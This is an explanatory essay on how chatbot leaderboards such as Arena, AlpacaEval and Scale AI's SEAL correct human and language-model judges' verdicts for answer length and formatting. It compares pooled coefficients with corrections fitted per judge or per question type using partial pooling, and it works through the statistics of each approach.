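# How the effect of length and formatting on judgments varies by judge, question type and debate topic

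## How style control estimates the effect of length and formatting

Style control is a statistical correction for rankings of AI systems. Researchers build these rankings from thousands of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a language model given instructions for choosing, reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Some choices may depend on an answer's length, headings, bold type or bulleted lists, while most readers of the ranking care about what the answers contain. Style control estimates how much these features raise an answer's chance of being picked and removes that gain from the ranking.

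The best-known source of verdicts is a public website that began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. In the set-up that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, a visitor types a question, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names. Similarly, in AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them to believe. In both cases, a response may win because it is longer or neater.

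Longer answers tend to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers a rival leaderboard, gives win rates by the difference in length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with ties making up part of the remainder. Raw win rates like these can't be used to correct for length, because the models that write more may also be better. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point and asked people to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of unequal length, but across the ten models, the typical length of a model's answers also correlated at 0.78 with its overall rating. Isolating the effect of length therefore requires estimating it together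 with the strength of the models.

### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 75% chance about 1.1 and a 25% chance about −1.1. Statisticians like this scale because they can add the effects of separate influences without pushing a probability above 100%.

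The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every competitor one number for its strength. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, and $p$ is the probability that A's answer wins, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B .$$

Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the recorded verdicts. Only differences between strengths matter, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. Arenas usually rescale the strengths to resemble chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyses the French government's arena Compar:IA, uses a scale on which a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Huang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, while the Compar:IA analysis drops ties.

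### The style terms

In August 2024 the research group behind Chatbot Arena published a version of this regression with extra terms for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists in markdown, the plain-text notation that chat interfaces turn into formatting. For a single feature the equation becomes

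$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z ,$$

where $z$ is the style difference between the two answers and $\gamma$ is the style coefficient, the change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of that difference. With four features there are four such terms. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients at the same time, and the style-controlled ranking orders the models by $\beta$ alone. That amounts to setting every $z$ to zero, or, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) puts the question, asking what judges would prefer if all answers had the same style. (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already asked this about length, for a language-model judge.)

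A regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length when it covers many models and each writes at different lengths on different questions. If there were only two models and one always wrote exactly twice as much as the other, no number of verdicts would separate strength from length, and statisticians would say the style coefficient is not identified. When Zilinskas and colleagues left model strengths out of their regression, a typical difference in bold type was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. When they included strengths, the figure fell to 11%. For average sentence length it fell from 24% to 2%, which means that nearly all of the apparent preference for long sentences arose because better models tended to write them.

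The adjustment can change a model's rank substantially. In LMSYS's table, when the regression includes all four features, Grok-2-mini falls from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rises from 16th to 10th. Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

### What a coefficient of 0.24 means

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), a follow-up that added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features, reports a coefficient of 0.2381 for answer length. Since $e^{0.2381} \approx 1.27$, one unit of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.27. If two models are equally strong, their odds start at 1, so the longer answer's probability of winning rises from 50% to 1.27/2.27, or about 56%. The probability shifts less when the models are unevenly matched. For example, a favourite with an 80%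 chance of winning would rise to roughly 83.5%. On the 400-point scale, one unit of length equals about 41 rating points.

One unit is not a token, or a hundred tokens, or a doubling. LMSYS starts from the ratio

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The point of dividing by the total is that 20 extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a ratio of 0.02) and matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (a ratio of 0.33). LMSYS then "normalizes" this ratio without spelling out how. Huang and colleagues, who fitted their ratings the way Arena does, fill in the step: they standardise the ratio over all the contests, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Their formula also confirms that the coefficients sit on the natural log-odds scale, which is what the conversion to 56% requires.

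So the size of a unit depends on the collection of verdicts. If the standard deviation of the ratio were one third, one unit would correspond to an answer being twice as long as its rival. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, length alone could then raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to at most about 67%. If the standard deviation were one fifth, one unit would correspond to an answer being only one and a half times as long. Anyone comparing two judges' coefficients needs to standardise both sets of verdicts with the same standard deviation. Otherwise the judges can seem to differ only because they saw different pairs.

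Dividing by the total can also give very different amounts of formatting the same ratio. For example, the ratio is 1 both for one header against none and for twenty headers against none.

Other arenas measure style differently. Scale AI uses the plain difference in token counts. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference without dividing by the total, so they warn against comparing their coefficients with Arena's. The fits below use the same method, though each has its own standard deviation.

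| Fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, all four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| LMSYS, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Chen and colleagues, emoji and tone added | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

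The first two rows show why it is risky to read one coefficient on its own. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the list coefficient drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. The regression divides the association that correlated features share, and the division depends on which features the analyst includes. In the last two rows, the length coefficient more than doubles between rounds and the effect of bold type disappears, but these estimates rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes. The 95% intervals for length overlap, running from −0.04 to 0.37 in the first round and from 0.24 to 0.56 in the second, and the models also changed between rounds.

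### One coefficient or many

Everything so far has used a single $\gamma$ for each feature. That is a pooled coefficient: one number fitted to all judges and all questions together. Nothing in the mathematics requires it. If $j$ stands for the judge and $q$ for the type of question or the topic of a debate, the more general equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_{jq}\, z ,$$

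with a separate coefficient for every combination. Dropping the $q$ leaves $\gamma_j$, a judge-specific coefficient. It is often handy to write $\gamma_{jq} = \bar\gamma + u_j + v_q + w_{jq}$, that is, an overall average, plus how far this judge departs from it, plus how far this type of question does, plus whatever is peculiar to the combination. Pooled style control assumes that the last three are all zero, or at least that ignoring them does little harm.

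The general version needs more data. With ten judges and eight types of question, it has eighty length coefficients instead of one. Huang and colleagues had 795 votes and were still unsure whether their single length coefficient was above zero. Split evenly across eighty combinations, those votes would come to about ten each. Partial pooling is a compromise between one shared coefficient and eighty separate ones, in which a judge's estimate depends more on the group's when that judge has given few verdicts.

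If the coefficients do differ and the analyst fits only one, the result is an average, and the weights are worth writing down. Treating the strengths as known and the differences between coefficients as modest, the pooled estimate is approximately

$$\hat\gamma \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^2\, \gamma_{jq(i)}}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the verdicts and $\gamma_{jq(i)}$ is the true coefficient for the judge and question type of verdict $i$. A verdict counts for more when the contest was close and when the two answers differed a lot in style. Mostly, though, the weights follow the number of verdicts. Take one judge with a length coefficient of 0.6 and another with 0, and let them see similar pairs. If each gives 1,000 verdicts, the pooled coefficient comes out near 0.3, which describes neither of them. If the second judge gives 3,000, it comes out near 0.15.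 No judge has changed, only the mix of verdicts that someone happened to collect.

In the Compar:IA votes, the overall estimate for code blocks seems to average out opposite associations in different tasks. Over all questions, code blocks had no detectable association with winning. The odds rose by 0.8% per standard deviation, with an interval that included zero. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by task, the odds rose by 13% for coding requests and fell by 6% for writing requests. Averaging over a mix dominated by ordinary prose would produce a null result like this. The evidence is suggestive at most, because they sorted the prompts with keyword rules that nobody had validated on these data, and a third of the prompts landed in "other".

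### Effect and bias

A positive length coefficient means that judges choose longer answers more often than the models' strengths would predict. This effect of length is a bias only if judges favour longer answers more than the content warrants. Establishing a bias therefore also requires a standard for what the content was worth, which the verdicts don't provide.

The estimated effect of length can include the effect of better content. The strengths $\beta$ measure how good each model's answers are on average, not how good a particular answer is. Suppose that on a given pair, A's content is better than B's by $d$ more than their strengths predict, and that the judge responds both to $d$ and to length for its own sake, with a bias $b$. The log-odds are then $\beta_A - \beta_B + d + bz$. If longer answers also tend to have better content, so that $d$ is on average $cz$, the regression estimates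 the length coefficient as roughly $b + c$. More verdicts make this estimate more precise, but they don't separate $b$ from $c$.

$c$ is probably above zero for some questions. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right, and it calls its own analysis observational for this reason. Zilinskas and colleagues face the same problem. In their data, models that use more formatting have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). This could equally be because formatting sways voters or because better models organise their answers better. Style control would remove a bias in the first case and part of the quality in the second.

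The problem is easier to see in Scale AI's regression, which also includes the time each answer took to load. Users favoured slower answers. Waiting cannot improve a text, so the coefficient must reflect something else. Scale AI suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression may lack a variable that is correlated with both delay and quality.

In the first round of RSI Arena, a fifth of the weakest model's answers ran to fewer than 150 characters. Style control raised its rating by 91 points, treating part of its losses as a penalty for brevity, but many of those short answers were probably incomplete. After retraining, the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and even with style control on, its gap to a fixed reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the longer answers contained more that people wanted, or a single linear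 term for length corrects too little when answers are that short. Retraining may also have improved the model in ways unrelated to length.

The two parts of the sum can also vary separately. How much useful content comes with extra length probably depends mostly on the question, since a proof needs more room than a date. How far a judge favours length for its own sake may depend more on the judge. Two judges who saw different questions could therefore have the same coefficient but different biases, and a judge with no bias could have a coefficient that rises from one type of question to the next.

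## The case for one correction for all judges and questions

Most people who consult a ranking want to know which models answer better over a broad mix of questions, and care little whether length swayed one visitor on one question. Someone with that aim can accept that the effect of length varies and still prefer a single coefficient for each style feature, because errors in individual verdicts should largely cancel in the total and the alternatives have their own drawbacks.

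Separate corrections are less precise than a single one. If an analyst splits the verdicts evenly among eight types of question, the confidence interval for each type is almost three times as wide as the pooled one (the square root of eight is 2.8). Splitting by judge is worse on a public site. About 60% of Scale AI's participants had judged three pairs or fewer, which is too few to estimate a person's preference for length. The pooled coefficient also seems to change little over time; *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published by LMArena (now Arena), describes the style coefficients as "fairly stable."

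A correction that differs by question type also depends on how the questions are sorted. In 2025 LMArena changed the language model that assigns prompts to categories, and the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following dropped, largely because of the switch. Against reference labels, precision (the share of prompts put in the category that belonged there) rose from 0.57 to 0.89, while recall (the share of the category's prompts that the classifier found) fell from 0.89 to 0.70. If the style correction had depended on these labels, the switch could have changed the ranking even if every visitor had voted the same way.

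A pooled correction is also easy to add and check. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding such terms as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, and outsiders can refit the rankings with LMArena's public code, *Arena-Rank*.

The remaining advantage is protection against gaming. If longer answers win more often, a developer can raise a model's ranking by making it wordier. The best test of whether a correction prevents this comes from a benchmark with a language-model judge.

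### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. For evaluated model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the regression is

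$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_x .$$

The first term is the difference in strength. In the second term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. The third term allows for difficulty, since the baseline may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. In this term, $\delta_x$ measures how hard an instruction is, and $\psi$ measures how strongly difficulty affects each model.

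| Quantity | Differs by evaluated model | Differs by instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, $\theta$ | yes | no |
| Length coefficient, $\phi$ | yes | no |
| Difficulty, $\delta$ | no | yes |
| Response to difficulty, $\psi$ | yes | no |

The method has a separate length coefficient for each of the more than 120 evaluated models, but it assumes that a model's coefficient is the same for every instruction. One unit of extra length therefore adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a coding request as on a poem. The difficulty term doesn't relax this assumption, because it changes how well a model is expected to do on an instruction, not how length affects the result. The method doesn't model differences between judges, since each leaderboard has a single judge.

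The researchers fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ set to one. Then they hold those difficulties fixed and estimate the other three quantities for each model separately. As a result, adding a new model never changes the scores of earlier ones, which matters for a leaderboard that people cite.

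They set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and recompute the probability for each of the 805 instructions. The average of these probabilities is the corrected, or length-controlled, win rate. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

#### Verbose and concise prompts

To test for gaming, the researchers told models either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. They then compared win rates with and without the correction. These are the results for four of the six models, in per cent:

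| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The correction reduced the amount by which one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 41 points to about 10. Over all six models, the relative spread across the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%.

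The improvement is uneven, though. Converting the win rates to log-odds makes models at different levels comparable. On that scale, the correction removes nearly all of the gap between verbose and concise answers for Mixtral, 78% of it for GPT-4 Turbo and 42% for Claude 2.1, but slightly widens it for Alpaca 7B. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can be better.

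#### Truncated answers

Fitting a separate length coefficient for each model lets the correction be gamed in another way. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all of the shortened answers lost, and the few uncut ones won. The regression therefore attributes the losses to brevity and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

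Their remedy was regularisation, a small penalty on large values of $\phi$. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to a model's strength first and use length only to explain what is left over. This cut the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and hardly affected honest entries. A length coefficient shared by all the models would probably weaken the attack further, since one entrant's answers could hardly move an estimate based on more than 120 models. This favours pooling, at least across the models under evaluation.

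The researchers also computed the win rate separately for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averaged the two. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, because one of the two groups can contain very few answers. Dividing the win rate by a function of average length made the score less sensitive to truncation (3.6 points) but more sensitive to verbose prompts.

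#### Agreement with human voters

The main evidence for the method is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models that appear in both rankings, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the difference between the two correlations has a reported p-value of 0.07.

The Arena leaderboard they used for comparison dates from March 2024, five months before Arena had any style control, so the human ranking still included any credit visitors gave answers for being long. The higher correlation therefore can't show that the corrected scores measure content alone. Plausibly, the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than the visitors did, so removing the whole effect brought its ranking closer to theirs than leaving it in.

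A smaller check supports the idea that rankings can stay the same when the judge changes. When the researchers used Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large as the judge instead, the five models they compared stayed in the same order. The win rates changed considerably, though. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 34.3% with Mistral Large and 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. This was an easy test because the five models differ a fair amount in strength, but the result is reassuring for someone who only wants the order.

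### What Arena's correction moved, and how Arena uses it now

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang begin the post that introduced style control by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. On hard prompts, LMSYS reported Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B third.

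Later corrections changed the rankings of similar kinds of models. When Arena added emoji and tone to its correction in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. In Scale AI's ranking, controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

These shifts show that the correction matters, but they are weak evidence that it is accurate, because the corrected order matched what the researchers expected from the start and nobody had an independent measure of answer quality.

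Arena's current use of style control varies by arena. A dataset of past leaderboards that it released in 2026 has versions with and without style control for the text, vision, search and document arenas. The other six arenas, which cover web development, images and video, have no style-controlled version.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. While it studied the difference, it made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking, without the correction used for chat, the default for search.

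Arena has also added pooled terms for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. It gave each advantage one coefficient in the regression. The term for the left-hand answer is specific to votes from these sessions, so Arena already lets one correction depend on where a vote came from.

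### Whether the errors average out

We can test the argument that errors cancel with made-up numbers. Suppose half the verdicts concern coding and half creative writing, the length coefficient is 0.6 in coding and 0 in creative writing, and all of the effect is bias. If the pairs of answers are similar in both halves, the pooled coefficient is about 0.3. The table gives the average effect on three models' log-odds of winning.

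| Where the model writes one unit more than its rivals | Unearned gain | Amount removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only in coding | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Only in creative writing | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The argument holds exactly for the first model, because the correction takes away too little in coding and too much in creative writing, and the two errors cancel. For the second model, the correction removes only half of the unearned gain. It takes 0.15 from the third model, which had gained nothing from its extra length.

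If $z_q$ is a model's average style difference on question type $q$, $\gamma_q$ the true coefficient there and $\hat\gamma$ the pooled one, the error in the model's average log-odds is

$$\operatorname{mean}(\gamma_q z_q) - \hat\gamma\,\operatorname{mean}(z_q).$$

When $\hat\gamma$ equals the mean of the $\gamma_q$, this is the covariance between $\gamma_q$ and $z_q$. It measures how much the model tends to write more where length helps it more. **Averaging works when a model's style differences are unrelated to the size of the coefficient**, however much the coefficients vary. If they are related, collecting more verdicts won't reduce the error.

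The pooled coefficient must also be the right average. Pairs that differ more in length carry more weight in the regression. If answers to coding questions vary more in length than stories do, the pooled coefficient will be above 0.3, and the correction will subtract too much even from the model whose answers are longer on every type of question.

An error of 0.15 equals 26 rating points on the 400-point scale. That is more than the 22 points that separate the third model from the eighth in the sample ranking that accompanies Arena-Rank. The correction's errors alone would put the second and third models in the table 52 points apart. Errors of this size could reorder several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard, though they would change little on one with wide gaps between models.

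The condition is easier to meet for differences between judges than for differences between questions. A model can write longer answers to some kinds of question than to others, but it isn't told who will judge them. If every judge reads every pair, the errors cancel in each pair's average log-odds, because all the judges see the same style difference. Random pairing does nearly as well over many verdicts. On Arena, however, judges write their own questions, so their tastes may be correlated with the kinds of question they ask.

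Scale AI's design is more exposed because one of the two answers comes from the model the user was already talking to. If people who like long answers tend to choose wordy models, those models' judges will have above-average length coefficients, and a pooled correction will remove only part of what the models gain from length.

The same condition limits what the AlpacaEval tests can establish about gaming. The verbose and concise prompts applied to all 805 instructions, so they resemble the first row of the table, where a pooled coefficient does best. A developer who knew where length raises scores could add it only there. If the second model also wrote one unit less than its rivals in creative writing, its average style difference would be zero, and the correction would remove none of its 0.30. Only the truncation attack varied length selectively from one instruction to the next, and in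 that test the correction made the score worse than no correction.

Anyone can check how far real models depart from the condition using the 140,000 votes that LMArena released in 2025, which include token counts, formatting counts and category labels. An analyst could estimate a length coefficient for each category, measure how much longer each model's answers are than its rivals' in that category, and compute the covariance of the two for each model. A pooled correction would cause little error for models with covariances near zero, and the other models' covariances would show how many places in the ranking it gets wrong.

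## The case for corrections that differ by judge and question

A pooled coefficient describes the judges and questions it was estimated from, and many people who want to correct for style have different ones. A developer who uses one language model to compare two versions of a chatbot needs to know how length affects that model's verdicts. The effect of length on visitors to a public website is a poor substitute and may even have the wrong sign. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, Claude slightly preferred the original answers to versions that the researchers had padded with filler. Correcting Claude's verdicts for a typical preference for longer answers would penalise the padded versions a second time.

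Proponents of separate corrections treat a style coefficient as specific to a judge and a kind of question, so they want to estimate $\gamma_{jq}$ for each combination instead of a single $\gamma$. This leaves too few verdicts to estimate each coefficient reliably. Partial pooling is the standard remedy, and how well it works depends mostly on how many verdicts each judge has given.

### Three ways to fit the coefficients

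Suppose each judge $j$ has a length coefficient $\gamma_j$. A pooled fit assumes all the $\gamma_j$ are equal. A separate fit estimates each one from that judge's verdicts alone. Partial pooling assumes the coefficients follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$, and estimates $m$ and $t$ from all the verdicts. The result equals the pooled fit when $t$ is zero and approaches the separate fits as $t$ grows.

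Let $\hat\gamma_j$ be the estimate from judge $j$'s own verdicts and $\text{se}_j$ its standard error. The partially pooled estimate is

$$\tilde\gamma_j = r_j\,\hat\gamma_j + (1-r_j)\,m, \qquad r_j = \frac{t^2}{t^2+\text{se}_j^2}.$$

The weight $r_j$ depends on the precision of each source of information, which is one divided by its variance. The judge's own verdicts have precision $1/\text{se}_j^2$, and what we know about judges in general has precision $1/t^2$. Dividing the first precision by the sum of the two gives $r_j$. For example, if $m = 0.25$, $t = 0.2$, and a judge's own verdicts give 0.65 with a standard error of 0.2, the two sources count equally and the estimate is 0.45.

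AlpacaEval's penalty on large length coefficients is similar to partial pooling, but it pulls estimates towards zero instead of towards the average judge. Pulling them towards the average judge makes more sense if most judges favour longer answers.

The same approach extends to question types. The model becomes $\gamma_{jq} = \bar\gamma + u_j + v_q + w_{jq}$, where the departures by judge ($u_j$), question type ($v_q$) and combination of the two ($w_{jq}$) each have their own spread. Ten judges and eight question types still give eighty coefficients, but these now share four parameters, the overall mean and the three spreads. If a judge has few verdicts on coding, its coding estimate also uses its verdicts on other questions and other judges' verdicts on coding.

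Partial pooling also gives a starting point for a judge that nobody has studied. Before any verdicts come in, the best guess for the new judge's coefficient is $m$, give or take $t$. Fitting each judge separately gives no estimate for a new one. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) has the same problem with leniency. Its five model judges differ by up to 1.10 in log-odds, and it estimates a fixed offset for each, so it can't put a sixth judge's scores on the same scale.

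Estimating $t$ takes many judges, though, no matter how many verdicts each one gives. Even with unlimited verdicts from each of ten judges, the standard error would be about 24% of $t$. With two judges, there is only one difference to estimate it from.

### How many verdicts a judge needs

Each verdict adds $p(1-p)z^2$ to the statistical information about a length coefficient. If the contests are nearly even and $z$ is standardised, this averages about one quarter. So $n$ verdicts add about $n/4$, and the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n/4} = 2/\sqrt{n}$.

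With $t = 0.2$, the weight on a judge's own estimate then simplifies to $n/(n+100)$. The table gives that weight and the typical error of each fit for a judge picked at random, assuming $m$ and $t$ are known.

| Verdicts from the judge | Weight on own estimate | Error, separate fit | Error, pooled fit | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
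| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Below 100 verdicts, a separate fit for each judge is worse than a pooled fit, which ignores the differences between judges. The crossover is at $4/t^2$ verdicts, so it moves to 400 if judges differ half as much ($t = 0.1$) and to 25 if they differ twice as much. In this calculation, partial pooling is never worse than the better of the two, and its advantage is largest around the crossover. With six verdicts it's nearly the same as the pooled fit, and with 1,600 it's nearly the same as a separate one.

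Showing that two particular judges differ takes more data than estimating one of them tolerably well. Suppose their true coefficients are 0.2 apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the difference must be 2.8 times its standard error. That standard error is $\sqrt{2}\times 2/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2\times 2.8}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

verdicts from each judge. Repeating the comparison within each of eight question types would take about 12,600 from each.

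Real regressions need more verdicts than the formula predicts. For the 795 votes in the first round of RSI Arena, the formula gives a standard error of 0.07, but the published interval implies about 0.105. For the second round, the formula gives 0.06 and the published interval implies 0.08. Reaching the formula's standard errors would take roughly twice as many votes, probably because some contests were lopsided and the regression also had to estimate the models' strengths and the effects of formatting. If the identity of the models explains half of the variation in length differences, only the other half helps to estimate the length coefficient, and the required number of verdicts doubles.

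The number of verdicts needed falls further if both judges read the same pairs, because much of the noise is then common to both and cancels out of the comparison. If the judges agree on about three-quarters of nearly even contests, as language models typically do, the number falls by close to half. So roughly 1,600 verdicts per judge is still a fair guide for two language models compared this way.

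It is easy to collect many verdicts from a cheap model judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from 21 language models for its dataset of 50,013 pairs of answers. With that many verdicts, partial pooling hardly changes the estimates, and each judge's verdicts can also be split by question type.

Human judges often give too few verdicts to estimate individual corrections well. Most of Scale AI's participants judged three pairs or fewer, which would give their own verdicts a weight of about 0.03. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, had the same problem with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. They found that people differ stably in how much weight they give to length. But a median of six conversations per person was too little to estimate those weights well, even though people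 rated up to four answers at a time and each conversation therefore carried more information than a single verdict. Adding information about the individual improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better pooled model.

An analyst can tell that people vary without knowing where each person falls. Six verdicts from each of thousands of people can give a decent estimate of $t$, since their separate estimates will spread more widely than chance alone would produce. What a person says can help with the individual estimates. In the PRISM data, participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. An analyst could let $m$ depend on such requests, so that the estimate for a person with few votes is pulled towards the estimates for people who asked for the same thing.

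Question types are more like model judges than like people, because there are few of them and a large arena has many votes on each. Splitting LMArena's 140,000 released votes evenly among eight types would give a standard error of around 0.02 for each length coefficient, even after doubling the variance as above. Separate corrections are less precise, which is a good reason to pool in a small study but a weak one in a large arena.

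### Why the pooled coefficient is smaller than the average

The pooled estimate is approximately a weighted average of the separate coefficients, as described earlier, when those coefficients differ modestly. In general, a pooled logistic coefficient is smaller than the average of the separate coefficients, even when every judge gives the same number of verdicts on the same pairs.

When two equally strong models give answers that differ in length by one unit, a judge with a length coefficient of 0 picks the longer answer 50% of the time, and a judge with a coefficient of 2 picks it 88% of the time. The average of these rates is 69%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.80, lower than the average coefficient of 1. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so the judge with the strong preference adds less to the combined win rate than its coefficient would suggest.

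If the coefficients follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and spread $t$, a standard approximation for the pooled coefficient at a style difference of $z$ is

$$\gamma_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,t^2 z^2}} .$$

With $t = 0.2$ and $z = 1$, the reduction is less than 1%, so differences between judges of that size hardly matter here. If $t$ were 1, the reduction would be 14%.

Other kinds of variation can matter more. Anything that moves the log-odds and is missing from the regression shrinks the length coefficient, even if it is unrelated to length. For example, if the quality of individual answers shifts the log-odds by a standard deviation of 2 around what the models' strengths predict, the length coefficient comes out about 35% too small. The estimated strengths shrink too, so the order of the models after the correction isn't necessarily affected. The shrinkage becomes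 a problem when someone takes a coefficient from one dataset and subtracts it in another, or compares a pooled coefficient with an average of judge-specific ones.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between judges. A judge that chooses erratically will have a small length coefficient and will separate strong models from weak ones less sharply, but it may well trade quality for length at the same rate as other judges. The regression can distinguish a weak preference for length from noise only if it also lets the response to quality vary by judge.

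### Skewed Score

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (July 2025) specify a regression with partially pooled length coefficients in *Skewed Score*. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. Its example is an imaginary researcher, Florence, who scores answers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether a language model could do the scoring instead.

For scores, the regression predicts a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cutpoints divide that scale into the ten grades. The position is a sum of terms:

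$$\text{position} = \text{baseline} + \text{grader} + \text{model} + \text{item} + (\text{grader} \times \text{item}).$$

The grader term measures how generous a grader is, and the item term measures how easy a question is. The last term measures whether a grader is unusually harsh or generous on a particular question. In the hierarchical version, each grader's generosity comes from one of two bell curves, one for people and one for language models. Florence can then compare the two groups, and the estimate for a colleague who graded only a few answers also uses data from the other graders.

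Length enters when the graders compare pairs of answers. The equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \text{pair} + \text{grader}_j + \gamma_j\,\ell, \qquad \gamma_j \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in tokens. This is partial pooling as described above, with $\mu$ for $m$ and $\sigma$ for $t$. The pair term replaces the difference in strengths. It gives every pairing of models its own number, so the regression can represent a grader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which Bradley-Terry rules out.

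The example has only two graders, Florence and her language model, so their verdicts carry almost no information about the spread between graders, $\sigma$. The estimate of $\sigma$ therefore depends mostly on the range of values assumed before seeing the data, which has a mean of about 0.8. With a spread that wide and a standardised length difference, 100 verdicts from one grader would get a weight of 0.94, so the two coefficients would be close to those from separate fits.

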